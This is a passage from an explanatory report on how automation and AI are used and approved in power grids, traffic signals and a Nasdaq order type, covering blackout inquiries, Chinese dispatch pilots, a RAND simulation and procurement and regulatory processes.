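| Automatic generation control | Any error that remains, and unplanned flows to neighbouring grids | New targets every few seconds, with full effect over minutes | Brings the frequency back to 50 Hz |

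Generators usually respond first, because they react to small changes in frequency. A governor on each turbine measures its speed and opens the valve as the speed drops. With a common setting, a fall of 2 Hz would take a machine from zero to full output, so a fall of 0.5 Hz would raise its output by a quarter of its capacity. To stop the fall in the worked example at 49.5 Hz, the grid would need about 8 GW of machines with that setting and room to increase their output. Batteries can follow the same rule much faster than turbines.

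This response stops the fall but leaves the frequency low. Central software called automatic generation control then corrects it. The software checks the frequency and the power flows to neighbouring grids against their targets, and sends selected power stations new output levels every few seconds. Some grids leave this job to staff, including Great Britain's, where the control room has traditionally sent the instructions.

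A remedial action scheme protects the grid against one known danger. If a line that carries hydropower out of a valley fails, for example, the scheme disconnects some of the valley's generators before their power can overload the remaining lines. Engineers work out the response in advance by studying what each failure would do.

Load shedding is the last resort. In England and Wales, relays at substations disconnect about 5 per cent of demand when the grid's frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, and more at each of eight lower thresholds, up to a total of about 60 per cent at 47.8 Hz. Engineers decide in advance which neighbourhoods lose power first when they assign circuits to thresholds, because a relay measures only the frequency and has no information about who is on its circuit.

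### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London. Protection equipment switched the line off and restored it about 20 seconds later, as designed. Almost immediately after the strike, the Hornsea One offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 megawatts (MW), a steam turbine at Little Barford power station tripped, removing another 244 MW, and many small generators on local networks disconnected. The grid lost a total of close to 1,500 MW. The system operator was holding about 1,000 MW of fast response, enough to cover the largest single failure it was required to plan for.

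That response slowed the fall and stopped it at 49.1 Hz. The frequency had begun to recover when a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped as well. At 48.8 Hz, the first stage of load shedding disconnected about 930 MW of demand and 1.1 million customers. The disconnection came about 75 seconds after the lightning strike, compared with five seconds in the worked example, mainly because the generator response had delayed it. Control-room staff called up more generation and brought the frequency back to 50 Hz within about five minutes. The local network companies reconnected everyone within about 45 minutes.

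The energy regulator, Ofgem, reported on the event in January 2020. Hornsea One's control system had become unstable when the voltage was disturbed, and its owner updated the software the next day. Many of the small generators had made the shortage worse by disconnecting under a rule meant to protect them. Their relays were set to disconnect them when the frequency changed rapidly, because this can mean that the local network has separated from the rest of the grid. Some relays had a threshold of only 0.125 Hz per second, half the rate in the worked example.

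The owners of Hornsea One and Little Barford each paid £4.5 million into a fund for energy consumers. UK Power Networks, a local network company, paid £1.5 million because it had started reconnecting customers before the system operator told it to. Reconnecting customers too early can bring the frequency down again, so the steps people take after an automatic action need rules too.

Rail passengers were disrupted the longest, although most lines kept power. Trains of one design shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and about 30 of them could not restart until a technician arrived. The grid's engineers had not chosen that threshold and apparently did not know about it.

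### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Load shedding worked in Great Britain because the problem was a shortage of power, but it could not stop the collapse in Spain and Portugal, where the problem was voltage. Nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time. Portugal's transmission grid was running again shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m.

Frequency is the same throughout a connected grid, but voltage, which is roughly electrical pressure, varies from place to place. Power stations help to hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. If the voltage goes too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage. They stop absorbing reactive power, and the lines that carried their output become lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage further, so more generators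 disconnect and the process repeats.

In October 2025, an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the sequence of events. Generators in southern Spain began to disconnect just before 12:33, and the grid lost more than 2 GW within about 20 seconds. The frequency then fell, Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, and the lines to France opened. Load shedding disconnected customers in both countries, but the grid collapsed within seconds. This was the right response to low frequency, but disconnecting customers also tends to raise voltage, so it could not fix the original overvoltage and may have made it worse.

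The Spanish government's inquiry, published in June 2025, found that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage that day. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they were required to, and some generators disconnected while the voltage was still within limits. Under the rules at the time, most wind and solar plants did not adjust voltage dynamically. The grid operator and the generating companies blamed each other.

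In the half-hour before the collapse, control-room staff damped two bouts of oscillation, partly by bringing more lines into service and reducing exports to France. These steps also raised the voltage, so human control did not guarantee safety. By the time the generators started to disconnect, no one could have intervened.

None of these inquiries blamed AI for either blackout. Both blackouts involved automatic equipment that different companies had set up for their own purposes, and some of it made things worse even though it worked as intended. That is a reasonable warning for anyone who adds learned controllers to a grid, but it is not evidence of how such controllers would behave.

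### Forecasting comes first

Machine learning has entered grids mainly through forecasting and other work in which a mistake takes time to cause harm. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) divide the uses into detection, prediction, optimisation and control, and business tasks such as answering customers. They argue that how much freedom the software gets should depend on the consequences of an error. An AI that writes customers' energy reports can run with little supervision, while one that controls protection equipment may need a conventional system to fall back on and conditions under which people take over.

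ERCOT, the grid operator that manages about 90 per cent of Texas's electricity demand, describes two machine-learning forecasting tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and the other how much power large flexible customers will use. Both update every hour and look ahead two hours, a day and a week. They average the results of seven models, with a neural network for some extreme weather. The forecasts go to staff and don't operate switches directly, though a bad forecast can lead staff to a poor decision.

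Faulty input data sometimes distort the prices that ERCOT's dispatch software calculates. A rule-based check looks for such errors, but it is slow, and some have gone unnoticed for more than six months. In August 2025 ERCOT was still developing a machine-learning replacement and described the early results as promising.

ERCOT's review also lists frequency control as a possible use of reinforcement learning elsewhere in the industry, but not at ERCOT itself. The possible uses it lists for ERCOT are mostly further kinds of forecasting and anomaly detection. One would correct predictions of the grid's inertia, the stored energy in the worked example. For emergencies, ERCOT suggests that language models could recommend steps such as load shedding to operators, which would be an advisory system. It says adoption has been slow partly because engineers find it hard to see how the models reach their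 results. Other obstacles are poor data, a shortage of trained staff and security standards that restrict cloud computing.

An AI system that detects problems can also control equipment if someone connects its alarm to a switch. Stewart and colleagues give the example of wildfire monitoring in California, where an AI warning about a sparking power line can shut the line down. A false alarm would then cut off power to customers who were in no danger, unless a dispatcher had to confirm the warning first.

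In China, too, much of the published work concerns planning. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) describes a large model for the Yalong River's hydropower, wind and solar plants. An official at the operating company told Xinhua that analysing incoming water and planning operations now takes about ten minutes with the model, down from one to two hours. The model drafts several plans, and professionals make the final decision, according to the project's technical lead.

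### From advice to control

One example of AI control that already operates, at least in part, outside research laboratories is the virtual power plant, which coordinates many small devices as if they were one power station. At a charging station in Chengdu, electric cars can sell electricity back to the grid for 2 or 3 yuan a kilowatt-hour at peak times. Liu Chang, a supervisor at the local grid company's vehicle service, told Xinhua that once resources like these cars join a virtual power plant, AI will schedule charging and discharging within limits the owners set, such as a minimum battery level.

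A mistake with one car matters little, but China's virtual power plants could adjust up to 20.4 GW at the end of June 2026, ten times the loss in the worked example. That capacity is only about 1.3 per cent of the record national demand of 1,551 GW reported in 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026), and many separate companies control it. The danger would come from a common error that made much of it respond at once, much as identical trading agents might all sell together.

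The other example is Entergy Louisiana, a utility that uses AI to find transformers close to failure from customers' meter data. Stewart and colleagues call it a successful case of closed-loop optimisation and repeat a claim that it has prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes, or about 90 minutes per outage, partly by rerouting power automatically. The benefit is small if each minute counts one customer without power, but much larger if it counts a whole circuit. Crews also replace transformers on the system's advice, and the figures do not show how much of the benefit came from AI switching anything itself.

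In their white paper, Stewart and colleagues describe mostly research on AI for faster control. Engineers have studied reinforcement learning for automatic generation control, batteries and network switching, usually training it on a simulated grid. In a more cautious design, a neural network proposes an action and a conventional calculation checks that it stays within the limits on voltage and power flow. Stewart and colleagues also list one commercial product under "Autonomous Grid Control", from Google and its Tapestry project, but give no results from a working grid.

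AI has not taken over the fastest layers, for good reason. A governor needs one measurement and one simple rule, and engineers can calculate what thousands of them will do together. A learned controller would have to improve on that without adding untested ways to fail. It has more to offer where the best action depends on hundreds of changing conditions and there are minutes to find it, as in local networks with many solar panels.

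### The Zhejiang pilot

Xinchang is a county in Zhejiang province with many small solar and hydropower plants. On sunny days they can produce more than local customers use, and the surplus flows back towards the main grid. This reverse flow can overload transformers and raise voltages on equipment designed for power flowing the other way.

State Grid Zhejiang is testing an AI dispatch agent that it trained by reinforcement learning. On 12 June 2026, as temperatures and solar output rose, the agent issued commands to halt hydropower units and automatically changed the operating arrangement of two 35 kV lines and three 10 kV lines. This eliminated reverse flow, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026).

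As reported, the agent acts rather than proposes. The evidence for this is stronger for the lines than for the hydropower units, because the word "automatically" describes only the line changes. Staff at a hydropower plant may have received the command and stopped the machine themselves. The report also doesn't mention whether a dispatcher approved the plan first. Unless State Grid publishes a record of who authorised each step, the system is best described as a pilot, in one county, of a learned controller that apparently acts on its own.

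The reported benefits are less clear. State Grid says its solar forecasts for the area are 97.2 per cent accurate, but doesn't say how it measures accuracy. The local rate of renewable energy consumption has risen by about 32 per cent in a year, but the weather, new equipment or changes in demand could explain part of the rise. A fairer test would compare Xinchang with a similar county over the same months.

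The same company runs an AI agent called Guangqing for dispatchers in Hangzhou. Like Qihang in Jiaxing, it is an advisory system. On 6 August 2026, a warning appeared that a 220 kV substation might become overloaded. Mo Yajun, who leads a control team, typed the problem into a computer and received a load map and a plan for supplying customers by other routes. Her team then issued the orders, Zhejiang Daily reported. She said the plans save at least half an hour compared with working them out by hand.

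The other system acts automatically but shows no sign of learning. It sounds like rule-based automation with better instructions for handling failures. On 6 September 2026, a fault occurred on a 10 kV line in Shaoxing, the city that includes Xinchang. The system tried to isolate the fault by remote control, but a switch jammed. An older version would have stopped and waited for a person, but this one moved on to the next switches and cut off a larger section (朱 and 钱, 2026, *开关拒动仍能自动隔离 浙江配网“自愈”能力再升级*). If its first choice of backup supply fails, it tries the others in order of priority.

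Each time the Shaoxing system widens the isolated section to cut off a fault, it may leave more customers without power. That is usually better than leaving the fault connected, but someone has to decide how far the system may widen the section before it stops and alerts a human.

### How much further will it go?

Chinese industry insiders expect people to keep making key dispatching decisions, with AI assisting, for a long time, according to a July report in 经济参考报. The climate scientist Chen Deliang said in the same article that dispatch affects public safety, so an AI has to explain its answer and point out the risks. The Xinchang pilot does not necessarily contradict these views, because switching a few local lines may not count as a key decision.

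The boundary is likely to move, though. On 1 December 2026, China's National Energy Administration included a control hub for very large cities in a list of 93 AI energy projects (徐 and 张, 2026, *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单*). State Grid Zhejiang leads the project, which covers perception, understanding, decision and control. The hub is still under development, and it is unclear from its description whether a person will approve each action.

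Researchers at South China University of Technology have proposed a framework for introducing language-model agents to grid dispatch in stages (朱, 2026, *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*). The agents would start with narrow tasks such as forecasting and accident analysis, then work across several control desks, and only later coordinate dispatch from start to finish under human supervision. At every stage, the software would limit them to a set of safe actions and check that the grid could survive the loss of any one component. People could take over at any time.

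This proposal would give the agents more authority as they earn trust, but it leaves open how they would show that they can handle rare emergencies. An agent that performs well for two years has mostly shown that it can handle ordinary days. The blackouts of 2019 and 2025 came from combinations of failures that might never occur during that time. The agents would also have to be tested in simulated emergencies, and someone other than the supplier should choose them.

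经济参考报 reported that Margaret, the chief executive of an energy company, said at the Hainan forum that greater reliance on algorithms requires clear authorisation, human supervision and accountability in daily procedures. In a case like Xinchang's, a first step could be a written list of the switches the agent may operate, with the name of the person who approved it.

### A game in which more AI makes things worse

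Many AI systems on one grid might not work well together, even if each works well alone. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) explore this with a simulated electricity system in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not had formal peer review.

The game has two kinds of player. Generating companies choose how much power to produce and want low costs. Aggregators, which manage demand for groups of customers, choose how much power to use and want the benefits of consumption. All players also face a penalty proportional to the gap between total supply and total demand, so each player's success depends partly on what the others choose. The score for the whole system combines the benefits, costs and penalty.

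At each step, the simulation randomly picks one player to reconsider its choice, unless a communications failure has cut that player off. The player usually takes the most profitable option but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(T × payoff), so a higher T means fewer poor choices. If T is 3 and there are two options whose payoffs differ by one unit, the player picks the worse one about once in 21 turns.

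The crucial assumption is that players with AI can consider every possible level of production or consumption, while those without it consider only levels close to their current one, because people may be cautious or unable to evaluate a big change. The researchers tried 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI users on each side, and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps.

With few AI users, the system's score rose steadily towards its maximum, near zero. With a moderate number, it got there faster, though the working paper is inconsistent about whether the best case had three or six AI users on each side. As AI spread further, more of the runs fell away from the maximum towards a stable but much worse score of about −4.5 million. In the researchers' version of the original game, no run that reached that level recovered.

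Suppose a generator is producing 100 MW. Without AI, the choice is limited to outputs between 95 and 105 MW, so a poor choice adds at most 5 MW to the gap between supply and demand, and the next player can probably correct it. With AI, the choice ranges from zero to 300 MW, and a poor one could add 200 MW to the gap. The next player may lack the capacity to correct the error, may be of the wrong type, or may make a poor choice of its own.

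So the damage comes more from the size of the possible mistakes than from AI as such. The original game, by Wang and colleagues (2020), had no AI users, but every player could consider every option. When Tapia and colleagues rebuilt it, they found a stable result far below zero, as Wang and colleagues had. They also found the maximum near zero, which Wang and colleagues had not reported, but most runs that began to slip from it ended at the much lower result. Adding AI users to the new version therefore brings it closer to the original, because AI removes the caution of the players who had been stabilising the system.

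The decline disappears when AI users, like other players, can consider only small changes. The system then rises to a stable score of about −970,000, which is far better than −4.5 million but worse than the roughly −15,000 it reaches with only a few AI users. The researchers think a somewhat wider range of choices might do better. The decline also does not appear when AI gives players only a different advantage, such as more frequent decisions, more reliable communications or a higher chance of picking the best option.

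Tapia and colleagues name three conditions that together produce the problem: unrestricted actions, widespread use and some chance of a poor decision. Actions are more restricted on a real grid, because a large power station cannot jump from 100 to 300 MW in an instant. A real grid also has a system operator who can instruct several companies at once, which nobody in the game can do. The game leaves out frequency, stored energy and load shedding. Its results cannot be used to predict how likely a real grid is to decline, and the researchers present their findings as suggestions for further work.

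Their practical advice is to limit the actions AI can take, keep people overseeing it, or use it first where a mistake would not be critical. The first is the easiest to check. An engineer can set a maximum change per command with a simple rule outside the learned controller, so the limit holds even if the controller was poorly trained. Xinhua Silk Road's account of the Xinchang agent mentions no such limit, although halting a hydropower unit takes it from full output to zero in one step.

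## How did software come to run traffic signals, and who approved it?

Software has more time to act when it controls traffic signals than when it controls a power grid, and a bad decision usually delays people by only a minute or two. Perhaps for that reason, cities have long let software change signals without a person approving each change. SCATS in Sydney and SCOOT in Britain have adjusted signal timings from detector readings since about 1980.

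Most signals are still simpler than that. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* divides them into three types. Fixed-time signals follow a schedule that engineers base on manual traffic counts. Vehicle-actuated signals respond to detectors, usually under the road, that sense cars. Adaptive signals use sensors and algorithms to follow traffic across several intersections. Aleksandar Stevanovic, a traffic engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, told the magazine that only 4 to 5 per cent of US signals are adaptive. The common adaptive systems cost tens of thousands of dollars per intersection.

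### How an adaptive signal decides

In 2012, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University switched on Surtrac, a system that changes traffic signals on its own, at nine Pittsburgh intersections. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) describe in *SURTRAC* how a small computer at each intersection does this. Cameras count vehicles at the stop line and further back. The software groups them into queues and platoons (bunches of cars moving together) and predicts when each group will reach the intersection. It then treats the intersection as a machine that can do one job at a time, with each group as a job, and searches for the order that causes the least total delay to vehicles.

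In the pilot, the software planned 120 seconds ahead. It can recalculate the plan every second and extend or end the current green light. Each computer also sends neighbouring computers a forecast of the traffic it is about to release, so they can plan for cars their own cameras cannot yet see.

Surtrac therefore runs in a closed loop. It works out new plans from current traffic instead of following fixed thresholds, but people wrote its goal and search method, so it is not a learned controller.

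The ordinary signal controller stays in the roadside cabinet and still enforces minimum and maximum green times and safe changes between greens. If a link to a neighbouring junction fails for more than about 20 seconds, Surtrac estimates the missing traffic from recent flows. If the failure lasts longer, Surtrac can use default green times. The controller also keeps its old settings in memory so that engineers can restore them.

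### Whose delay counts?

The goal of "least total delay to vehicles" isn't neutral, because it doesn't count people. Suppose 20 cars, each with only a driver, are approaching on a main road. A car with one person and a bus with 30 are waiting on the side street. Four pedestrians are waiting to cross the main road, which they can do when the side street has a green light. If the main road goes first, the car, the bus and the pedestrians wait another 20 seconds. If the side street goes first, the 20 cars wait 15 seconds each.

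| | Main road first | Side street first |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to vehicles | 2 × 20 = 40 vehicle-seconds | 20 × 15 = 300 vehicle-seconds |
| Delay to people | 35 × 20 = 700 person-seconds | 20 × 15 = 300 person-seconds |

Software that counts vehicles gives the main road the green. If it counted people, it would choose the side street.

Total delay also doesn't account for how long anyone has already waited. Holding two vehicles for one more second adds two vehicle-seconds, whether it is their first second or their hundredth. If more groups of 20 cars keep arriving on the main road, the side street can be kept waiting until the controller's maximum green runs out. Surtrac lengthens those maximums when it starts up, to allow longer greens. The engineer who sets them is deciding the longest wait, and a city council could vote on that number without understanding the scheduling method.

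Pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh waited longer while cars idled less, according to Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*. Mobility Lab reports that the operators responded quickly to early complaints. Smith and colleagues had already listed better service for pedestrians among the improvements under way. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes a later upgrade, made at the city's request, that coordinates the signals with the walk signs to give people much more time to cross.

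Seattle had similar trouble with a different system. In spring 2017 its transportation department switched on adaptive signals along the Mercer corridor. *Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb* (Ostrow, 2017) describes a 68-year-old resident who at first thought she had slowed down, because the lights now changed before she could get across. The Urbanist, an advocacy outlet that also published Ostrow's article, complained that pedestrians got a "don't walk" sign even while cars going the same way had a green. A plausible reason is that the software can't end a green early once the walk sign appears, since someone who walks a metre a second needs 20 seconds to cross a 20-metre road. If it withholds the sign, it can still cut the green short to suit car traffic.

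### Surtrac's trial results

The developers tested the first nine intersections by driving 12 busy routes through the area. They drove each route 12 times in March 2012 under the old timings and 12 times in June under Surtrac, with an extra Friday run in each month. Average travel time fell by 26 per cent and waiting time by 41 per cent. At midday 11 of the 12 routes improved, but in each of the other three periods of the day only eight did, so some drivers fared worse even when only vehicle delay is counted.

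These results are old, and the developers tested their own system, with only three or four runs for each period. Traffic was about 5 per cent heavier in June, which should have worked against Surtrac, but a before-and-after test can't rule out other changes between the two months. Outside rush hours, the old timings didn't coordinate the intersections, and the biggest gains came at midday. Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer who works on a similar problem, told Scientific American that such results all depend on "the baseline you're comparing to".

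A later evaluation on a 23-intersection corridor in Pittsburgh used a better method, comparing traffic with Surtrac on and off. Drivers stopped significantly less often and journey times became more reliable. Speeds improved on several stretches at certain times of day, but fell significantly on one road at midday. The Carnegie Mellon team helped collect the data, so this test was not fully independent either. *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, an older Federal Highway Administration report on adaptive signals more generally, found that average travel times in its validation tests did not distinguish adaptive control from ordinary coordinated timing. Adaptive signals probably help most where the old timings are poor or traffic is unpredictable.

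### Green Light leaves the decision to engineers

Google's Green Light uses machine learning but only advises engineers, which makes it nearly the opposite of Surtrac. It uses the movements of phones running Google Maps, rather than roadside sensors, to infer how a signal is timed and where cars stop. It then suggests a change, such as moving a few seconds of green from one road to another. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, city engineers accept or reject each suggestion on a dashboard and make the change with their own tools, in as little as five minutes.

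The engineers' review seems to affect which of Green Light's suggestions cities adopt. Green Light has had a single goal, fewer stops for cars, and Google picked test intersections without busy pedestrian crossings or bus lanes. In Manchester, engineers often ignored its suggestions because they had deliberately timed signals to favour buses or to keep commuters out of residential streets. Seattle tried one suggestion and reversed it because it brought no net benefit. An autonomous system with the same goal would have overridden Manchester's bus policy unless someone had written that policy into it.

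Google's headline figures of up to 30 per cent fewer stops and 10 per cent lower emissions are early estimates of potential, and the emissions figure comes from a model that treats all traffic as one type of vehicle. Boston has better evidence. The city had retimed or coordinated 114 intersections on Green Light's advice by May 2025, and it measured the results with the traffic-data company INRIX. Delay fell by an average of 13.5 per cent at newly retimed intersections, and unnecessary stops by 20 per cent, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*.

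INRIX is independent of Google, but the city's announcement doesn't mention a comparison with similar intersections that kept their old timings. Boston's engineers also retimed 81 signals by traditional methods that fiscal year. Comparing those signals with the ones retimed using AI would show how much the AI adds to what engineers already do.

### City Brain

Hangzhou's City Brain, which the technology company Alibaba built, acts on a larger scale than either. In April 2016 the city's administration asked for help with traffic, and the first version began work that October. In its first year it controlled the lights at 128 intersections, where average speeds rose by 15.3 per cent, according to Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China*. By the launch of the second version, the system covered more than 1,300 traffic lights and sent alerts to the phones of over 200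 traffic officers, the city's police chief said in *Alibaba Cloud Launched ‘ET City Brain 2.0’ in Hangzhou*, an article from Alibaba's own news outlet, Alizila.

CNN (2019) reported that Alibaba credits City Brain with Hangzhou's fall from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities. This is weak evidence, because a city's rank also improves when traffic elsewhere gets worse, and Hangzhou had been rationing new number plates since 2014. The traffic police in Xiaoshan district ran more than 60 field tests, and China Daily (2018) reported that emergency vehicles saved an average of seven minutes per mission. Without the test design or an outside evaluation, it is hard to know how much of any gain came from the software. It is also unclear from these accounts whether a trained model or conventional optimisation chose the green times.

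Newer Chinese systems don't necessarily act more freely. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025) describes a model that the traffic police developed and trained on police strategies and road rules. The services it lists across 33,000 intersections are monitoring, congestion alerts and diagnosis of common problems. These are mostly advisory, although the city also claims promising results in signal timing.

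### What a learned controller would add

Researchers usually train a signal controller by reinforcement learning in a traffic simulator. The controller receives the queue lengths, chooses which direction gets the next green, and is given a score, for example one that rises as total delay falls. After many simulated hours, it has learned a policy that maps queue lengths directly to a choice, whereas Surtrac searches through possible plans. The policy may also use patterns that engineers' models leave out. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of one intersection, average delays were 11 to 32 per cent lower than under well-tuned vehicle-actuated control, depending on the direction of travel.

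The difficulty is moving controllers from the simulator to the street. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in another that stood in for the real world. They added sensor faults, a delay between a command and the change of lights, different driving conditions such as snow, and a different goal. Each kind of change made the controllers perform worse. The delay reduced performance most, but methods that predicted what traffic would be like when the command took effect recovered most of the loss. For sensor faults, driving conditions and goals, a remedy that worked on one road network could fail on another, and sometimes every remedy performed worse than using none.

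Changing the goal again raises the question of whose delay counts. A transport agency may care about emissions, safety and fairness, while the simulator's score mainly measures delay. Controllers trained on that score did worse on the agency's goals than controllers trained directly on those goals. Even this benchmark covers only vehicles, with pedestrians left for future work.

Unusual traffic is another obstacle. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) identifies traffic demand outside the training data as a key challenge, along with avoiding retraining for every new network. A city most needs its signals to work when traffic is unusual, such as when a stadium empties after a cancelled match. As with AI on power grids, a good record on ordinary days would not show that a learned controller can handle such surges.

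### Who approved these systems?

Different bodies approved these systems, often through an agreement with a supplier. In Pittsburgh, Surtrac began as a university research project. It received about $1.3 million from a hospital group and several foundations and about $500,000 in government grants, according to TribLive. Iteris' *CMU Surtrac Signal System* states that Carnegie Mellon operates the system on the city's signals under an agreement with the city. On 9 October 2015, the board of the city's Stadium Authority approved an expansion to 28 intersections on the North Shore, as Route Fifty reported in *Pittsburgh expanding test of traffic management system* (2015).

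Elected members sometimes vote on traffic-signal software. On 16 October 2025 the council in Fresno, California, approved contracts worth $656,000 for adaptive signal software at 26 intersections. The item's published title gives the supplier, the prices and the streets, but not what the software is meant to minimise (City of Fresno, 2025). Such a vote gives democratic approval to the spending, but much less clearly to the choice of whether to favour drivers or pedestrians.

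Vancouver joined Green Light on 17 July 2026 through a direct agreement with Google, without competitive bids, as Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports. The city pays nothing, can leave with 60 days' notice and does not connect Google to its signals. Those terms make such a simple procedure easier to defend than it would be for a system that changed the lights itself.

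### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego's "smart streetlights" concern surveillance rather than signal control, but they are useful evidence about procurement because the council voted for the system without foreseeing its main use.

On 13 December 2016 the San Diego city council unanimously approved a contract with GE Current for energy-saving streetlights, about 4,200 of them with sensors. The ordinance it passed mentioned traffic control, parking and public safety as possible uses. The San Diego City Attorney's Office (2020) pointed out in *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* that a schedule in the contract listed a service that provided "photos and video" from the lights. But four council offices told La Prensa San Diego that staff briefings had not covered the cameras. No council member asked about the cameras before the vote, and the resolution did not mention them.

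Both accounts can be true, because members could have found the video service in the contract's schedule but would have missed it if they relied on the briefing and the resolution. The City Attorney's Office had also prepared the resolution, so its report was partly a defence of its own work.

In August 2018, police investigating a killing asked for footage from the lights. According to Vice, neither the public nor the council knew for months that police were using it. The police department adopted a written procedure only in March 2019, and by January 2020 it had requested footage in more than 200 investigations. Police said the footage had helped solve more than 100 crimes, and that they looked at it only after a crime and never watched live. This was a real benefit, but the council had not debated it. The city could have kept the traffic data without the video. Portland, Oregon, used the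 same equipment for planning and stored no footage.

In September 2020 the mayor ordered the sensors and cameras turned off until the city had rules for them. The council passed the final ordinance, a prior-approval law, in 2022. According to Cities Today, it requires public consultation, review by a privacy advisory board and council approval for new and existing surveillance technology.

Under the new procedure, the council approved cameras and automatic number-plate readers on 500 streetlights on 1 August 2023, Axios reported in *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023), although the privacy board had advised against the plan. The 2019 police procedure had banned plate readers on the lights, so the council openly approved a more intrusive system than the one that had caused the scandal. This time the police request set out who could see the data and how long the department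 would keep it, according to the City of San Diego's *SDPD Receives City Council Approval to Use Smart Streetlight, Automated License Plate* (2023).

According to Cities Today, the ordinance defines surveillance technology as technology that collects information someone could link to a person or group. Software that only counted cars and changed the lights would probably fall outside that definition, even if it made pedestrians wait a long time.

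## How can such a system be deployed without a vote in the legislature?

Legislators usually vote only on the act that first delegates the decision to someone else, and the law seldom requires more. A system can then be deployed in five ways: a regulator approves it under a broad statute, an operator installs it under an existing licence, someone connects an advisory tool to the controls, disclosure rules don't cover it, or the executive orders it.

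All five can be lawful delegation if the law gives the decision-maker this power and the decision stays within its limits. Evasion means describing, dividing or timing a project so that an approval the law would otherwise require never happens. A delegation can be unwise, or broader than a constitution allows, without being an evasion.

### Nasdaq's AI-timed order

Nasdaq, a US stock exchange, runs an order type that uses a controller trained by machine learning. Nasdaq (2023) announced it as the first AI-powered order type on any exchange. Congress did not vote on it. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires an exchange to file rule changes with the SEC, which publishes each proposal for comment and approves it if it is consistent with the Act.

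The order is meant for investors, such as pension funds, who care more about price than speed. It stays hidden and trades halfway between the best price a buyer is offering and the best price a seller will accept. If those are $10.00 and $10.02, it trades at $10.01. A faster trader who sees a fall coming could sell to the pension fund at $10.01 just before the price drops, so Nasdaq makes each order wait before it can trade. The wait was half a second in 2018 and 10 milliseconds from 2020. A longer wait gives more protection, but the investor misses more trades.

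In December 2022 Nasdaq proposed to let a model set how long certain orders wait before they can trade. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) explains the method. Nasdaq trained the model by reinforcement learning, in a simulation based on trading in early 2022, to complete more trades and reduce the price moves that follow them. Every 30 seconds, for each stock, the model uses 142 types of data to either leave the wait unchanged or lengthen or shorten it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. In Nasdaq's simulations, the rate of completed trades rose by 20.3 per cent and the later price moves shrank by 11.4 per cent.

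Fixed rules limit how the model can change the wait. The wait starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds and normally has to stay between 0.25 and 2.5. The model needs at least 90 seconds to raise it from the starting value to the maximum. If a share's price becomes unusually unstable, a rule overrides the model and sets the wait to 12 milliseconds. The wait also defaults to 12 milliseconds if the model's signal fails to arrive.

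The review took 260 days, and Nasdaq amended its proposal twice. The SEC's order discusses letters from two critics, Joseph Saluzzi of the firm Themis and R.T. Leuchtkafer, who wrote four times. They complained that Nasdaq had disclosed only some of the 142 types of data, and Nasdaq then published the full list. Leuchtkafer also objected that Nasdaq's test for bias left out the least active firms. Nasdaq then tested those firms and reported that none of them would have completed a smaller share of trades. Public comment improved the disclosure but had less effect on the system, since the final amendment made no material change to how the model works.

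The hardest legal question was whether the model exercises discretion. US rules define an exchange partly by its use of "established, non-discretionary methods", whereas a broker can use judgement in handling a customer's order. Leuchtkafer argued that a model that retrains is closer to a broker, because it could treat the same order differently in May and August even if market conditions were identical. The SEC disagreed because Nasdaq had fixed the model's goals, data and limits in advance, and the algorithm could not depart from its programming between retrainings.

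But the SEC accepted that the model's complete details were "for most intents and purposes, not readily intelligible". It approved the model's limits without being able to predict each decision. That is reasonable when the worst permitted choice is a wait of a few milliseconds in an order type that nobody has to use. The reasoning would be much weaker for a load-shedding controller, which could stay within its limits and still cut power to the same district every time.

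Nasdaq retrains the model every week and doesn't need new approval when the weight given to each type of data changes. It does need approval to change the data, the limits, the 30-second interval or the override. It must keep every version for the SEC to inspect on request, and warn traders if it expects a new version to change results by 10 per cent or more. In effect, the SEC approved future models in advance, on condition that they stay within the limits.

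Even the SEC's commissioners did not vote. Staff in the agency's Division of Trading and Markets signed the approval under authority the commissioners had delegated to them, though a single commissioner could have demanded a review. The process was public and followed the statute. The stakes were also low, since the existing version of the order accounted for about 0.12 per cent of US share trading by value in July 2023.

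### Grid standards and the industry ballot

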